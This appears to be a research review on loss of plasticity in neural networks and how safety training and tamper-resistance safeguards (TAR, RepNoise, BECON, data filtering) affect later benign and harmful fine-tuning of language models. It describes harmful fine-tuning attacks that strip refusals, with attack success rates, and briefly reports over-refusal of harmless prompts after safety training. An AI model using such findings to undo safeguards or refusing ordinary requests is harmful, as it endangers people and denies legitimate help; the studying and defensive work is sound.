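Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained some image classifiers from random weights on a full set of labelled photos, and others on a random half of the photos before continuing on the full set. Both groups learned the training photos equally well, but those trained on half first did worse on new photos. On CIFAR-10, a standard photo collection, an 18-layer network scored 74.4% when trained on half first and 78.0% when trained on the full set from the start. The two halves came from the same collection, so clashing data cannot explain the gap. A few passes over the first half were enough to cause damage. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch.

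In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photos, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% of test photos right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they were barely better than a simple linear network, and sometimes worse. In another experiment, the team taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time, and compared it at each step with a network trained from scratch on the same kinds. They kept training the first network on the old kinds, so forgetting could not explain a difference. The incrementally trained network was more accurate at first, but began to decline relative to the other after 40 kinds and finished 5% less accurate.

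These experiments also suggested some warning signs. The weights of a network that is losing plasticity often grow. Many modern networks rescale their internal signals, which cancels the overall size of the weights, so an update of a given size makes less difference when the weights are large. Many units also go dormant, meaning that they are almost never active and add little to what the network can represent. Most remedies target one of these signs. Ash and Adams shrink every weight towards zero and add a little noise before the next round of training:

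new weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

Dohare and colleagues instead reset a tiny share of little-used units at each step, and their networks kept their plasticity.

### When language models start to lose plasticity

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in language models. They trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into vectors. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. It then repeated the sequence with fresh samples, for up to 48 cycles of 40 billion tokens each.

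After every cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. The main training never included Vietnamese, so the language was new to the model at every test. The team also reset the optimiser, which carries over information from earlier updates, at the start of each language, so any decline in learning speed had to come from the weights.

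Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC) of the validation loss, the model's prediction error on held-out Vietnamese text, over the course of the Vietnamese training. A model that learns quickly brings the loss down early and so has a smaller AUC. The team compared each cycle k with the first:

change in per cent = 100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

A negative value means the model learned Vietnamese more efficiently than it had after the first cycle, and a positive value means it learned less efficiently.

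Every model eventually got worse, but most improved first, because learning other languages helps with a new one. Bigger models improved more, with AUC (lower is better) falling by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest. The team defined the onset of plasticity loss as the lowest point of the smoothed AUC curve and used extra Vietnamese tests to locate it more precisely.

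| Parameters | Language blocks before onset | Tokens before onset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

The onset is when a model learns Vietnamese best, so a model somewhat past it may still learn better than it did early in training. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset at 80 billion tokens but did not fall back to its first-cycle level until 320 billion.

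The team fitted a power law to these results, where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before onset and P is the number of parameters:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts the onset at 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and at about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Both figures are rough, since the 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times the size of the largest one tested. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data do not rule out an onset that grows in direct proportion to model size.

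The decline can occur without abrupt switches between languages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and all three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. This result is relevant to ordinary pretraining, which also uses a broad mixture of text.

The warning signs from image networks were unreliable. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights shrank for 12 cycles while plasticity was getting worse. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew while plasticity was still improving. Over 95% of the units in one layer of that model went dormant, but dormancy did not keep rising in the 12-million-parameter model, which had the most severe plasticity loss. Changes in attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, were no more reliable.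 Some heads concentrated on very few tokens and others spread their attention almost evenly, but neither change consistently tracked the loss of plasticity. Larger weights or more dormant units after safety training would therefore not show that a model had become worse at learning, which has to be tested by training it on something new.

### Longer pretraining and weight decay

The plasticity of a released model can matter in practice. For *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model, and trained them to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate for each one. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test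 of instruction following, and 2% lower on science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the onsets that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues later estimated.

Only part of the effect is plasticity loss. A lower score on instruction following means the model learned the new skill less well, while a lower score on the science questions, which test knowledge from pretraining, means it forgot more. The team measured the two separately by fine-tuning a much smaller model, with 30 million parameters, on six tasks after different amounts of pretraining. Even with the best learning rate for each case, very long pretraining eventually worsened results on the new task for two of the six tasks, and worsened prediction of ordinary web text after fine-tuning for four.

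Springer and colleagues explain the damage by what they call progressive sensitivity. The same amount of random noise in the weights harms a model more the longer it has pretrained. They derived a similar effect for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns strong features of the data first and weaker ones later. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² of error. But if noise with variance γ² then disturbs the weights, using that feature adds error too. The net change in error from learning it is at least

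2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the width of the network. This is positive when σ is less than 2dγ², so beyond some point each weaker feature makes the disturbed network worse overall. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, though less randomly than noise.

In contrast, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe overtrained models as more plastic, because they gain new features and lose old ones more readily. They attribute the problem to lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the model in a sharper minimum, where small weight changes have larger effects. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting rose suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. The number of tokens probably still matters, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those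 with more pretraining were more sensitive.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining does less damage to OLMo-1B when the switch from pretraining to instruction tuning is gradual, or when the fine-tuning data include some pretraining text. Damage that looks like a permanent change in the network may therefore come partly from starting the next stage abruptly.

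Developers can also influence plasticity through weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them. Models pretrained with weight decay above the usual 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, even when they had been slightly worse at predicting text before it. For example, raising weight decay to 0.3 in a heavily trained OLMo-2 model increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved reasoning after fine-tuning.

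Han and colleagues also fine-tuned models for safety, combining 20,000 ordinary instructions with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to 100 harmful prompts. They report that higher weight decay during pretraining helped on this task too. This suggests that a more plastic base model learns safety better, but the experiment did not test whether learning safety makes the model less plastic afterwards.

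### How a safety stage compares

The safety runs of Han and colleagues give a sense of scale. The largest had 22,000 examples, of at most 2,048 tokens each, and made three passes over them:

22,000 × 2,048 × 3 ≈ 135 million tokens

The true number is probably much lower, since few examples would reach the maximum length. Even the higher figure is only 1/13,000 of the estimated onset for a billion-parameter model, and less than 1/200 of the onset for the smallest model that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, which had 5 million parameters. Lu and colleagues used an unusually large amount of safety text, 500 million tokens, in their experiment on a billion-parameter model, but that is only about 1/3,600 of the estimated onset.

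Safety training, however, starts from a network that has already been pretrained. Llama-3-8B had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and by the power law, a model of that size starts losing plasticity at about 10 trillion. If the estimate is right, its plasticity was already declining before safety training began, and any further training could reduce it more. But the decline seems too slow to matter much. After its onset, the 27-million-parameter model took another 240 billion tokens just to lose its earlier gains. Fine-tuning also usually changes the weights less per update than pretraining does. Han and colleagues used a peak learning rate 40 times lower for fine-tuning their OLMo-2 models than for pretraining them.

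A stronger objection is that token count is the wrong measure of how much training a model has had. Ash and Adams saw damage after a few passes over a small set of photos, and language models can also lose plasticity when they train repeatedly on the same examples. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes before reinforcement learning. The two versions started reinforcement learning with similar scores on a mathematics test, 15.2% and 15.8%, but the 32-pass version improved much less. Its weights had moved far from those of the base model, and its outputs had become overconfident, much like the entropy collapse seen in other models fine-tuned for too long. During reinforcement learning, its gradients were larger but its weights changed less.

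Post-training can therefore reduce plasticity with far fewer than a trillion tokens. Whether safety training does so would depend on how often it repeats the same examples and how hard it pushes the model towards a few fixed answers. Thirty-two passes is far more than the three that Han and colleagues used. The mathematics experiment also used the same subject in both stages, so the extra passes may have made the model rigid about mathematics without making it slower to learn other things.

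Direct comparisons of later learning support the same conclusion as the token counts. In experiments by Ung et al. and Hsiung et al., safety-trained models learned later tasks about as well as models without safety training, or better. A large general loss of plasticity should have lowered their scores on these tasks. The experiments could still have missed a small loss, because both teams measured only final scores on a few tasks, and a model that learns more slowly can catch up by the end of training.

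### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of safety training on plasticity, researchers would take three copies of the same model. One would go through safety training (A). Another would go through an equally long neutral stage (N), with harmless questions and answers in place of the safety data. The last would have no extra training. All three would then learn the same new material, such as a language absent from their earlier training, with a fresh optimiser and the same number of updates. AUC would show how efficiently each one learned:

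cost of safety content = AUC(after A) − AUC(after N)

cost of further training in general = AUC(after N) − AUC(no extra stage)

A positive number means less efficient learning.

The copies should also learn several unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and a language. If safety training slowed learning on only one task, the likely cause would be a clash with that task. If it slowed learning on all of them, loss of plasticity would be more plausible. A single test could mislead. In the three smallest models studied by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the AUC for Vietnamese was 1.2% to 1.9% lower after training on English than after training on Japanese. This difference came only from which language the models had trained on earlier, and it is similar in size to the largest improvement in the study over many cycles.

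No published study appears to have run this experiment with safety training. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) has the closest design. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a game in which the model chooses A or B twice. One copy in each pair earned rewards that depended mostly on its own choices. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Each copy then learned a new version of the game with different symbols, starting with a fresh optimiser. Schulz measured improvement from each copy's starting score, so that a head start would not count as faster learning.

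The copies whose choices had affected their rewards improved by 4.0 percentage points more on the new game than the copies whose choices had not (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2), and were ahead in all eight pairs. The earlier stage had lasted only 64 updates of eight plays each, so very short training can change how fast a model learns next, at least when the tasks are closely related. But the change was mostly a benefit, since reference copies with no reward training learned about as fast as the copies whose choices had not mattered. Without Schulz's reference copies, which serve the same purpose as the neutral copy in a safety experiment, the result could have looked like damage to the slower copies.

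*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer in subject matter. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful financial advice, then on sound advice, then on harmful advice again. The sound advice seemed to make the model less able to learn from the second round of harmful training when the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones, but the model could learn the harmful behaviour again once the team matched their lengths. Refusals are often short, so a neutral stage would need answers of matching length to avoid the same mistake. Rao and colleagues did not test how well the model learned an unrelated, harmless task after each round.

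## Do safeguards against harmful fine-tuning also obstruct benign fine-tuning?

Some safety training is meant to hinder later learning, whereas ordinary safety training might do so only by accident. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model to do harmful things. Researchers have therefore designed safeguards that make such training fail or take impractically long for most people. But harmful and benign fine-tuning use the same procedure and differ only in their data, so these safeguards may also obstruct benign fine-tuning.

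Few studies have measured how much safeguards hinder benign fine-tuning, and they tested models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effect is mostly small or absent on tasks far from the subject the safeguard covers. It should be largest on closely related subjects, such as ordinary biology when the safeguard covers dangerous biology, but the main studies did not test these. Some safeguards also make a model much less capable before anyone fine-tunes it.

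### Four criteria for a safeguard

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four criteria:

- **Resistance** means that harmful training fails. In the strong form, the model never passes a limit on harmfulness, however long the training lasts. In the weak form, passing the limit takes more training steps than an attacker can afford.
- **Stability** means that the model performs about as well on harmless tasks as it did without the safeguard.
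- **Generalisation** means that the safeguard also works against harmful data that the developer did not use to build it.
- **Trainability** means that benign fine-tuning still works about as well, in about as many steps.

They define trainability formally. If M is the original model, M\* the safeguarded one and g the score on a harmless task, then

best g(M\* after t₁ steps) ≈ best g(M after t₂ steps), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

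where ε is a small tolerance. A safeguarded model that reached the same score after ten times as many steps would fail the test.

A safeguard imposes an alignment tax if it lacks stability and causes negative transfer if it lacks trainability. If A\* is safety training that includes the safeguard, then in the earlier notation the safeguard itself lowers a benign user's performance by T(A→B) − T(A\*→B), and the whole safety stage lowers it by T(B) − T(A\*→B).

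Rosati and colleagues call only one of their criteria, trainability, optional, because a model that nobody could train would still be protected. They include it because fine-tuning is so useful that people with harmless aims would otherwise want to remove the safeguard. They also recommend testing trainability on tasks the model does badly before training, because a high final score on a task it can already do is weak evidence that it can learn.

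### Two ways to build a barrier

One family of methods trains the model against simulated fine-tuning. The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first suppressed a model's knowledge of a protected subject, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. TAR then repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for up to 64 steps, checks how the copy handles protected text, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will learn less. It minimises

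λ₁ × (what a fine-tuned copy has learned about the protected subject) + λ₂ × (damage to the current model's general abilities)

The first term is low when the copy's next-token predictions on protected text still have high entropy, meaning that they spread probability across many tokens. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, a newer method that simulates only one step. BECON trains the model to refuse while making the loss on harmful answers nearly flat around the released weights, so that a small step towards harmful behaviour achieves little. It also gives that loss very high curvature in some directions and very low curvature in others. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate low enough for the direction of highest curvature, which makes progress slow along the direction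 of lowest curvature.

The other family removes or scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful text. In RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) presented in *Representation Noising*, the training loss has three parts:

loss = (error on harmless text) + α × (distance of harmful representations from random noise) − β × (error on harmful text)

Minimising the loss keeps the model good at harmless text, makes it bad at producing harmful text, and pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise. The noise term matters because a model can stop producing harmful text but keep the information needed to produce it, in which case later training could quickly recover the behaviour.

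None of these three objectives directly rewards the model for learning harmless material later. TAR and RepNoise both protect the model's current harmless abilities (stability), but researchers have to measure afterwards whether the model also remains trainable.

### Why nearby subjects are most at risk

A model can pass every ordinary benchmark and still be almost impossible to train. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built such a model deliberately with a method called SpecDef. It rescales some of the weights in a way that preserves the model's outputs but makes the loss extremely steep in certain directions. Scores on four standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. But in the standard analysis of gradient descent, the learning rate must stay below

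2 / σ_max

where σ_max is the largest curvature of the loss. If the curvature rises a thousandfold, the highest usable learning rate falls a thousandfold, eventually becoming too low for the model to learn anything. SpecDef is meant to slow training on all data, so it gives up trainability by design.

Other methods try to slow only harmful learning. That is the goal in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), which studies a simple linear model where the effect of related data is easy to calculate. Suppose that X holds the inputs, θ is a fixed matrix that turns them into features, and a user trains only a final layer w to predict the answers y. The loss and its curvature are

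loss = ‖Xθw − y‖²

curvature = 2θᵀXᵀXθ

The curvature does not depend on the answers y, so a harmless task with the same inputs as a harmful one has exactly the same curvature, and any uneven curvature built into θ affects both equally. A harmless task can avoid this effect only if its inputs vary in different directions from the harmful task's inputs. Language models are far from linear, but the same concern applies to them because a textbook chapter on viruses and a protected document on viruses share vocabulary, concepts and probably many internal features.

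TAR could slow the learning of ordinary biology because its simulated training teaches the model to respond badly to updates from biological text. RepNoise could slow it by scrambling features the model also needs for harmless biology, which a user's training would have to rebuild. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns more generally that removing protected knowledge may also reduce knowledge the model should keep. The boundary between protected and harmless material is also gradual. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for methods that remove knowledge, treats general college biology as an intermediate case because it is closer to the protected material than unrelated text is but doesn't contain the answers to the protected questions.

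Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. When TAR succeeds in blocking the protected subject, training on protected material also leaves the model with poor general abilities. They therefore warn benign users to keep such material out of their data. A hospital or biology department would find that hard, because its ordinary documents might contain some of it.

### What researchers have measured

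The developers of the three methods compared different models. RepNoise's developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an already aligned model, with and without the safeguard, so their comparison isolates the safeguard's effect. The BECON results in the table compare the safeguarded Llama 2 7B with the base model, so they include the effect of the refusal training. TAR's developers, who used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave scores only for safeguarded models.

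| Safeguard | Harmless task | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.9% after | 93.5% after |
| BECON | AGNEWS (topics of news articles) | 84.1% after | 88.5% after |
| BECON | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 18.2% after | 16.0% after |
| RepNoise | ViGGO | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.83 |
| RepNoise | E2E NLG | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.25 → 0.74 |
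| RepNoise | DART | 0.23 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.53 |
| RepNoise | CACAPO | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.67 |
| RepNoise | Conversational Weather | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.25 |
| TAR, biology | Economics | not reported | 59.7% → 64.7% |
| TAR, chemistry | Economics | not reported | 58.6% → 62.8% |

RepNoise has the clearest results. Its five tasks involve structured data and text, and the scores measure the output's word overlap with a reference answer. The model did badly on all five before training and improved greatly, as a good test of trainability requires. The final scores with and without the safeguard differ by at most 0.01. But the safeguard targeted harmful answers to questions, which have little in common with these tasks.

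The TAR results show that a safeguarded model can still learn some economics, but they do not include the comparison needed to tell whether it learns as well as a model without the safeguard. Some of the improvement may come from restoring knowledge that the safeguard had damaged, since the biology safeguard had lowered accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7% before any fine-tuning. The damage could be greater in subjects related to biology, which that test left out.

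In BECON's mathematics experiment, the safeguarded model ended 2.2 points below the base model, which suggests that the whole safety stage slightly reduced later learning. But the test has about 1,300 problems, so each score has a standard error of about one point and the difference could be chance. Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had ordinary refusal training but no safeguard on the same kind of harmless mathematics data, and it scored only 12.2%. By that comparison, the safeguard improved later learning by almost 4 points. Booster, an older safeguard that also limits how much a small harmful update can achieve, reached 16.5%.

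The model with ordinary refusal training scored about 6 points lower than the model with no safety training. That is more negative transfer than in any of the nine pairs of tasks Ung and colleagues tested. The scores come from two separate comparisons, but the BECON model scored 15.97% in both, so the settings were probably the same. The refusal training was unusually intense, with 20 passes over 4,972 examples and no ordinary instructions mixed in. Hsiung and colleagues, who mixed refusals into 52,000 ordinary dialogues, found no such loss. Nguyen and colleagues did not train a comparison model for equally long on harmless answers, so the gap may come from long, narrow training rather than from refusals in particular.

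The safeguard also added little safety when the user's data were entirely harmless. After the mathematics training, a classifier flagged 1.9% of the BECON model's answers to malicious questions as harmful, compared with 2.1% for the model with ordinary refusal training. BECON had an advantage mainly when some of the fine-tuning data were harmful. Most users with clean data would therefore get little protection from the safeguard while still facing any drawbacks.

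### The cost before any fine-tuning

For some safeguards, the loss of ability before fine-tuning is a bigger and better-documented problem than slower learning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguarded models on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight points of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Two other methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered Llama models' scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing.

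Stronger protection tends to reduce a model's useful performance more. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on TAR's protective term from 1 to 4, accuracy on protected questions after attempts to retrain the model fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on general knowledge also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%. Careful tuning can limit the damage. Hossain and colleagues chose settings for each model and cut the loss from Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14 points to 8.

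These figures measure the alignment tax, and benign fine-tuning might remove some of it. But a user who fine-tunes a model for one task usually wants to keep its other abilities, and training on that task may not restore them. RepNoise and BECON show that the tax can be smaller. Across seven standard benchmarks, RepNoise lowered no score by more than two points and raised one slightly. BECON lowered scores on two of four benchmarks by about four to five points.

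### Filtering the training text instead

A developer can leave the protected subject out of the model's training data instead of building a barrier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text on potentially dangerous biology and some with that text filtered out. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a trained classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, and dropped only 5.0% of that stage's documents. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones did not get less training.

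The filtered models knew much less about the protected subject, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of harmful training on 300 million tokens of protected text, much longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Filtering pretraining data makes a model resist harmful fine-tuning by leaving it without the relevant knowledge. It does not add a penalty on learning, scramble representations or deliberately distort the curvature of the loss, so a filtered model should be about as easy to fine-tune on mathematics or customer service as any other model of its size and general ability. Adding safety text during pretraining differs from filtering because it teaches the model something new.

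Filtering might still make benign fine-tuning on biology harder. The strong filter flags words such as "pathogen", and the team chose to remove too much text rather than too little, so it probably also removed some harmless medicine and microbiology. A filtered model may then need more examples to learn a nearby subject because it has less background knowledge. In a short fine-tuning run, this could look like poor trainability even though the network's capacity to learn is intact. Training filtered and unfiltered models on the same harmless biology material, and comparing their progress at each step as well as their final scores, would show how much the missing background matters.

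## Can more safety training leave a model less safe after benign fine-tuning?

Even if earlier safety training doesn't hurt performance on the new task, a model with more of it might answer harmful requests more often than a model with less, after the same benign fine-tuning. That would be a net harm to safety, and it is the most surprising form of the claim that safety training makes later training worse.

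The closest evidence comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments with full fine-tuning, a small amount of extra refusal training left models less safe than none, but a large amount usually left them safer. Elasticity, the best-known theory of why safety training wears off, does not explain this pattern. The research that proposed it found that models with more safety training reverted faster, which suggests that the large amount should have left models the least safe.

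### Three amounts of refusal training

Guo and colleagues started from the released models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They left one copy of each unchanged, trained a second on 256 extra refusal examples, and trained a third on about 10,000. Each example paired a harmful request from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF with an explicit refusal written by GPT-4o. They made five passes over each training set, which works out to about 64 weight updates for the smaller set and 2,500 for the larger.

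They measured ASR on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The released Llama model began at 6.2% and the released Qwen model at 7.3%. Training on either amount of extra refusals brought both models to 0%.

The team then fine-tuned all the weights of every copy on ordinary instructions from Alpaca or Dolly. The table shows the ASR afterwards, averaged over two random seeds.

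| Model | Benign data | As released | 256 extra refusals | About 10,000 extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 from Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 from Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 from Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 from Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 from Alpaca | 71.2% | 74.8% | 67.6% |
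| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 from Alpaca | 57.9% | 69.4% | 57.6% |

The copy with 256 extra refusals ended least safe in every row. After 100 benign examples, its ASR was 4 to 10 points higher than the released model's, and 7.3 points higher on average. The small dose therefore did net harm, as defined, in all these cases. The copy given the large dose ended safest in every row but one, and after 100 benign examples its ASR averaged 5 points below the released model's.

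A before-and-after comparison would have missed the difference between the doses. With either dose, the model began at 0% and then lost most of its refusals, which would have looked like another case of severe forgetting. Only a comparison with the released model's result shows that one dose left the model worse off and the other usually left it better off.

The results were less consistent with LoRA.

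| Model | Benign data | As released | 256 extra refusals | About 10,000 extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 from Alpaca | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 from Alpaca | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 from Alpaca | 44.8% | 58.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 from Alpaca | 9.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

After 100 examples, the small dose of extra refusals was again the worst for Llama, 22 points worse than the released model and 13.5 points worse than the large dose. It was the best for Qwen. The released models became slightly safer after fine-tuning, so both doses did net harm to Llama. After 5,000 examples, the small dose was the worst for both models.

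Guo and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), a method that favours weights where small changes do little damage. After 100 Alpaca examples, the small dose of safety training again gave Llama its highest attack success rate (ASR), at 77.6% against 63.3% as released, but gave Qwen its lowest, at 18.7% against 32.7%. After 5,000 examples, the ASR fell steadily as the dose rose. For Qwen, it was 60.3% as released, 52.1% with the small dose and 34.2% with the large one.

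Models given the small extra dose ended less safe than models given no extra dose in 10 of the 14 comparisons, while models given the large dose ended safer than those given none in 11. These results suggest a problem with adding a short round of refusal training to a finished model. They don't fit a general rule that more safety training backfires.

### Other explanations for the harm

Two seeds are few for differences of this size. Fraser and colleagues saw a range of 9 points among five runs that differed only in the seed, though with a smaller model. Guo and colleagues list a second set of Llama results for 100 random Alpaca examples, where the ASR was 76.2% for the model as released, 83.0% with the small dose and 63.4% with the large one. The order matches the first set, but the scores differ by up to 4 points.

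The consistency across rows is stronger evidence than any single gap. If the order of the three copies were random and the comparisons were independent, the chance that the small-dose copy would end up worst in all four of the 100-example comparisons with full fine-tuning would be 1 in 81. But the Alpaca and Dolly runs for each model probably started from the same safety-trained copies, so a copy that happened to be fragile would count twice.

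The choice of benign examples also matters. When the team used Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety, the small dose was no longer clearly the worst for Llama. In order of increasing dose, one selection method gave nearly equal results of 52.7%, 54.2% and 54.6%, while the other gave 66.7%, 61.8% and 70.6%. With the second method, the small dose was the safest and the large dose the least safe.

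Also, the released models were already safety-trained, as their low starting ASRs show, so the experiment tests the effect of extra refusals on a finished model. Like Qi and colleagues' experiment, it cannot show whether safety training as a whole does net harm.

The comparison also lacks a control stage of equal length on neutral data. The small dose's 64 extra updates might have weakened the original safety training whatever the data contained, as benign fine-tuning often does. The new refusals would have hidden the damage at first, and the next round of fine-tuning would have exposed it by removing them. A large dose might avoid the problem by teaching refusal thoroughly enough to replace what it weakened. Guo and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the small dose did worse than both alternatives.

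*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how a control run can separate the two effects. It reports that adversarial safety data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 20–22% to 74–84% on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A control fine-tuning run raised the rate by only 8 to 10 points, so most of the increase came from the safety data. That experiment measured over-refusal, but not how much safety survives later training. A similar control for Guo and colleagues' experiment would replace the 256 refusals with 256 harmless questions and answers.

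The full fine-tuning was also unusually destructive. It made five passes over the 100 examples at a learning rate 2.5 times as high as in the safety stage. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. A customer would probably reject a model that had lost so much ability. LoRA did far less damage, with an MMLU score of 68.2% after 100 examples, so the LoRA results, where the two models disagree, may be closer to what a careful user would see.

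The large dose also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 5.6 points before any benign fine-tuning, which is an alignment tax. After 100 Alpaca examples, the large-dose copy scored 47.2%, compared with 55.0% for the released model. Guo and colleagues do not report over-refusal either, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the copies with an ASR of 0% would have refused.

On two other safety tests, the team compared the released model before fine-tuning with the large-dose copy before and after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the large dose raised the share of failed attacks from 44.8% to 90.5%, and benign fine-tuning then reduced it to 47.0%. These results confirm the forgetting, but they can't confirm that the large dose helps after fine-tuning, because the team gave no score for the released model after the same fine-tuning.

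### Elasticity and the size of the datasets

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a general reason why later training undoes alignment. They call it elasticity, the tendency of an aligned model to return to its pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned further. The paper won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

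The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code can store that token in

−log₂ p bits

A token that a model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and a token it gives a probability of 1/16 takes 4 bits. The better a model predicts a text, the shorter the code for it. Standard training minimises this code length, so the code length for a dataset shows how well a model has learned it. If fine-tuning makes the code for a set of refusals longer, the model has become worse at predicting them.

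Ji and colleagues consider three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for the later fine-tuning. Their theorem concerns how the compression of D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows:

rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of change for D₁

The vertical bars mean the size of a dataset. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes about 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

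Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness. The stretch is the change, Δ, in how far the model's predictions are from the dataset, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

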